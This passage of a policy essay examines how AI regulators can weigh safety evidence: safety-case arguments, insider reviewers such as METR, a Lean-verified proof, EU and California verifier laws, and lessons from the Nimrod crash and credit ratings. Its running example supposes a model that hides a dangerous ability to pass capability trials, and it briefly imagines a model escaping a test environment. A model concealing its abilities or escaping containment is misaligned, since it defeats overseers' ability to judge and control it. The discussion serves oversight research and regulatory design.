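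With a prescriptive rule, both sides can easily see whether the developer has complied. But a model that hides its abilities could pass the official tasks as easily as any others, and a developer that has complied has little reason to look further. A goal-setting rule lets the developer use better evidence, but may not settle the original dispute. The developer can argue that the 300 failed trials show it has done everything reasonably practicable, and the regulator can disagree.

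Goal-setting rules can also leave firms unsure what to write. Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003) reported in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* that British firms had trouble understanding what regulators meant by a "demonstration" of safety. Most reports described the firm's safety management system without showing that it could manage the hazards. Conlin and her co-authors recommended a common form of argument based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model. Toulmin separates a claim from its grounds (the supporting facts), the warrant (why these facts support the claim) and the backing (the experience that makes the warrant trustworthy). A strong argument also states how far one can rely on the claim and what would rebut it.

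In the running example, the 300 failures are the grounds, and the warrant is that a model able to carry out the attack would have done better. The regulator accepts the grounds but disputes the warrant, so the developer should strengthen the warrant's backing, for instance by showing that its tests have identified capable models before. Using the same form of argument can save the developer from gathering more grounds that nobody disputes, though it does not commit the two sides to the same standard.

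Whichever kind of rule they use, it helps to agree on the criteria before seeing the results. Suppose the developer could instead choose among five criteria afterwards, and a dangerous model had an independent 5% chance of meeting each one. The dangerous model would then have about a 23% chance of meeting at least one. If a harmless model would certainly pass in either case, choosing afterwards lowers the likelihood ratio from 20 to 4.4. A regulator who was initially 50% confident that the model was harmless should then become 82% confident instead of 95%. Early agreement also stops the regulator from making the criteria stricter after the developer has met them.

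However, agreeing to a criterion is not evidence that it works. If the regulator reluctantly agrees that 300 failures will be enough, and the model then fails 300 times, she has a good reason to grant the licence because the developer relied on her word. But she still has as much reason as before to doubt that failed trials show inability.

### Reproduction and inside access

Conlin and colleagues distinguish two tasks for a regulator. Verification means checking the data and confirming that the firm does what it says. Validation means judging whether the argument is complete and strong enough to support the claim. Outside laboratories and reviewers are most useful for verification.

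When the regulator discounted the developer's results because the two disagreed, the likelihood ratio fell from 20 to about 1.4. If a laboratory she trusts repeated the trials and also recorded 300 failures, she could use the ratio of 20 again. But repeating the trials would not resolve her doubt about hidden abilities, since a model that hid them from the developer would hide them from the laboratory too.

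A reviewer inside the company can also look for results that the developer did not report. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

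A reviewer's clean report is stronger evidence when the reviewer has both access and the right to publish. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer is withholding a bad result, and reviewers never report one that does not exist. If an outside reviewer would find a hidden result only 10% of the time, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, in favour of nothing being hidden. If an inside reviewer would find it 80% of the time and always publish it, the ratio is 1/0.2, or 5. If the developer could block half of those findings, the ratio would fall to 1/0.6, or about 1.7, even with the same access.

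Most evaluators have worse terms than METR. CNA describes three tiers of evaluators that Anthropic is developing, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. A regulator who reads that independent experts have examined a model therefore needs to know what they could see and whether they could have published unfavorable findings. Redactions raise a similar problem, which METR addressed in its report on four developers by stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

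Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors answer to a regulator, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even a reviewer free of that pressure may share the developer's standard. If METR's staff examined every record of the 300 trials and concluded that they were genuine and sufficient, a regulator who rejects such trials would still have the same objection.

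### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody could have read it all, but Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own computer checks also confirmed it.

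Someone who distrusts both Anthropic and Claude can accept this result, because a fairly small program checks that each step follows from accepted axioms and earlier steps, regardless of who found the steps or why. People still have to trust the checking program, though others can write a second one and compare the results. They also have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing extra. These tasks take far less work than reading 17 million lines.

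The regulator would presumably welcome a proof like this that the model cannot carry out the attack, but she is unlikely to get one. Someone would have to define the attack precisely enough to cover every way of carrying it out. The proof would also need premises about the model, the people who might use it and the computers it might target. A computer can check that the conclusion follows from these premises, but not, from the proof alone, that they are true. A program could check the calculation of the 1% bound from the 300 trials, which the regulator already accepts. She disputes that the practice tasks resemble the real attack closely enough to reveal the ability, and the formal argument would only assume that they do.

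Conlin and colleagues wrote in 2003 that scientific proof of safety was not achievable with the safety science of the time. They had more confidence in predictions about materials and structures than in predictions about people and organisations, and most safety cases depend on both. Proof is more promising for narrower claims. For example, engineers might prove that the software isolating a model never forwards the model's messages to the internet. The proof would apply only if staff had installed and configured the software as the proof assumes, and the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July followed a misconfiguration. Even so, it would leave the developer and the regulator with less to argue about.

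### Who defines adequate evidence for AI

Neither the European Union nor California relies on proof of this kind. Their rules divide the work of setting and applying a standard in different ways:

| Rules | Who sets the standard of evidence | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The law sets duties, and the provider proposes how to show that it meets them | The European Commission's AI Office |
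| California's SB 53, in effect since 2026 | Largely the developer, in its own published framework | The developer, with penalties if it breaks the law |
| California's SB 813, signed in September 2026 | Each verifier, using methods it describes when applying to the state | The verifier, if a developer chooses to hire one |
| California's November 2026 recommendations, not yet law | The state, through baseline standards | Independent verifiers, whom developers would have to use |

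The EU's arrangement gives the regulator the most power. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Some of the requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release. In others, the Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Such requests are a preliminary step, so they do not show what evidence the Office would consider sufficient.

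If a provider's answers are inadequate, the Office can go as far as restricting the model's availability in the EU. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A provider can argue for its own standard of evidence, but the Office can decide by a different one, even if that standard has not been shown to be better.

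California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. The California Legislature's summary of the law also mentions assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and civil penalties that the Attorney General can enforce. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that companies have much of the expertise and that regulating too early could entrench bad rules, so the law lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while the state checks what they say. A developer whose framework required 300 failed trials could break the law by running 200. It would be much harder to penalise the developer for choosing 300, which is the choice the regulator objects to.

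In September 2026 California added two laws about verifiers. One, SB 813, creates state-approved verifiers called independent verification organisations. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and a state agency decides who qualifies. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a commission on AI standards and safety, but legislators dropped the commission. The state therefore approves the verifiers without necessarily choosing a standard for them to share.

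The other law covers auditors more generally. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law, and they may not audit a company if their interests would impair their objectivity. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit and whether the company followed its own safety standards, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the preparations forward, setting deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the verifier criteria and 1 December 2027 for the register.

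The same order asked for advice on stronger measures. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. If legislators adopt them, developers will no longer be able to set their own minimum standard. California will then have to decide whether behavioural tests are enough, which its present laws leave to developers and verifiers.

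### When everyone accepts a bad standard

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire.

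Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards it had identified open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ supported the work without properly reading BAE's reports. The ministry followed a recognised process with an independent adviser, and all three organisations accepted the result. Their agreement was poor evidence of safety because they all assumed the aircraft was safe and none of them had tested that assumption.

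Conlin and colleagues had already warned that avoiding a catastrophe does not prove that a firm's controls work. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general for being too long, for leaving out the people who operate the equipment, and for setting out to confirm that a system was safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation devoted an appendix of its guide to his findings. An AI developer could repeat these mistakes in a document that followed every rule about format.

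The rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis show how payment can corrupt a common standard. Banks bundled loans and paid agencies to rate the bundles. Investors and regulators around the world treated the top rating, AAA, as a sign that a bundle was very safe. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, explains that if an agency would not give a bundle that rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that, of the mortgage securities given a top rating in 2006 by Moody's, one of the largest agencies, 83% were eventually downgraded.

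An investor who relied on a credit rating learned much less than she thought, because a bank could keep asking rating agencies until it found one that agreed to the rating it wanted. This was possible even though the agencies had government approval and everyone knew what AAA was supposed to mean. A developer who discloses only some of its test results misleads a regulator in much the same way, except that the developer selects the results, while the bank selected the agency that judged it.

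### Licensed private verifiers

Some policy researchers want governments to license private verifiers for AI. Scholl attributes versions of the idea to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, and to Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The government would set the outcomes that AI companies must achieve, and the verifiers would check whether companies achieved them. A developer could choose to join, and would gain some protection from lawsuits if a verifier certified it. A verifier that failed to ensure those outcomes could lose its licence.

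Supporters have good reasons for this division of labour. Elected officials can decide how much risk the public should bear, but they are poorly placed to judge how many trials would show that a model lacks a certain ability. Freedman hopes that verifiers will keep factual questions out of political disputes. Competing verifiers might also improve their methods faster than a legislature could amend its rules. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, cited flexibility as one reason for the law, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

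Scholl doubts that anyone can keep the facts out of politics, since vaccines became a political issue despite good evidence that they are safe. He is right, but a government laboratory would have the same difficulty. His objection about incentives is more damaging. Verifiers that depend on developers for work will tend to do the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as they can. If they miss something, the penalty may be small and come years later. Scholl mentions that accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Customers may not demand strict verifiers either, because some of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

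SB 813 deals with only part of this. It forbids verifiers to accept fees that depend on their findings, and requires the agency to consider conflicts of interest in its procedures for suspending them. But a verifier with a fixed fee still knows that a disappointed client can hire someone else next time. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. The law gives developers a weaker reward for certification than Fathom proposed, since an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That reduces the harm a bad certificate can do, but also gives developers less reason to seek certification.

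The choice of verifier is especially important when the dispute is about standards. Since each verifier proposes its own methods, the developer could look for one that considers 300 failed trials sufficient. An honest and competent verifier might hold that view without any pressure. The regulator would learn little from its certificate, because she could already expect the developer to find a verifier who agreed with it.

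One remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. CalMatters reports that the group that advised Newsom, which included Hadfield, recommended that California license verifiers and consider assigning them to developers. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Scholl replies that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. The state could keep some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose past judgements had turned out well. But this would work better for common problems than for catastrophes, which are too rare to show which verifiers predict them well.

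Making audits compulsory creates a different risk. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to meet a legal requirement. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. So if California requires verification, it will also have to specify what verifiers must look for, and the quality of that standard will matter as much as the verifiers' independence.

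### Standards that no evidence could meet

A regulator can make the mistake of setting a standard that no developer could meet. Conlin and colleagues asked whether regulations should specify the standard of proof for a safety case, and listed three candidates: beyond all possible doubt, beyond reasonable doubt, and on the balance of probabilities. Nobody can remove all possible doubt about a complex system, so a regulator who required it would in effect ban everything she regulates. Legislators may be better placed to make that decision.

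Often the regulator has not said what she requires. She rejects the 300 trials, then a study of the training data, then an examination of the model's internal workings, each time for a plausible reason. The developer can't tell whether it needs better evidence or is wasting its money. She may not know either, if she has only looked for faults in the evidence in front of her.

If the regulator states in advance what evidence would suffice, she has to work out whether anyone could produce it. Suppose she starts by putting the chance of danger at 50% and will weight the 300 failures by how well the tests catch models that engineers have trained to hide an ability. On the same assumptions as before, the tests would have to catch 8 out of 8 such models to bring that chance below the developer's approval threshold of 10%, and 998 out of 998 to bring it below her own threshold of 0.1%. If nobody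 could afford to build that many models, she would have to look for another kind of evidence, reconsider her threshold, or admit that she will not license the model.

If the regulator publishes the criterion, the developer could tune its tests to catch the particular models it expects engineers to build. The regulator can reduce this risk by announcing the number of models and the required success rate but keeping the models secret. She can also decide in stages. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to agree a schedule of submissions and to have a satisfactory safety case before starting certain stages, such as construction or commissioning. An AI regulator could similarly ask for less evidence before a small supervised trial than before a general release.

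Finally, the regulator should be able to revise her criterion if she learns something new. If another model escaped from a similar test environment after she published it, she would have good reason to change it, and the developer should not be able to hold her to the old version. So that she can't change it whenever she likes, she could say at the outset what kinds of discovery would lead her to reconsider it, and explain any later change by citing one.
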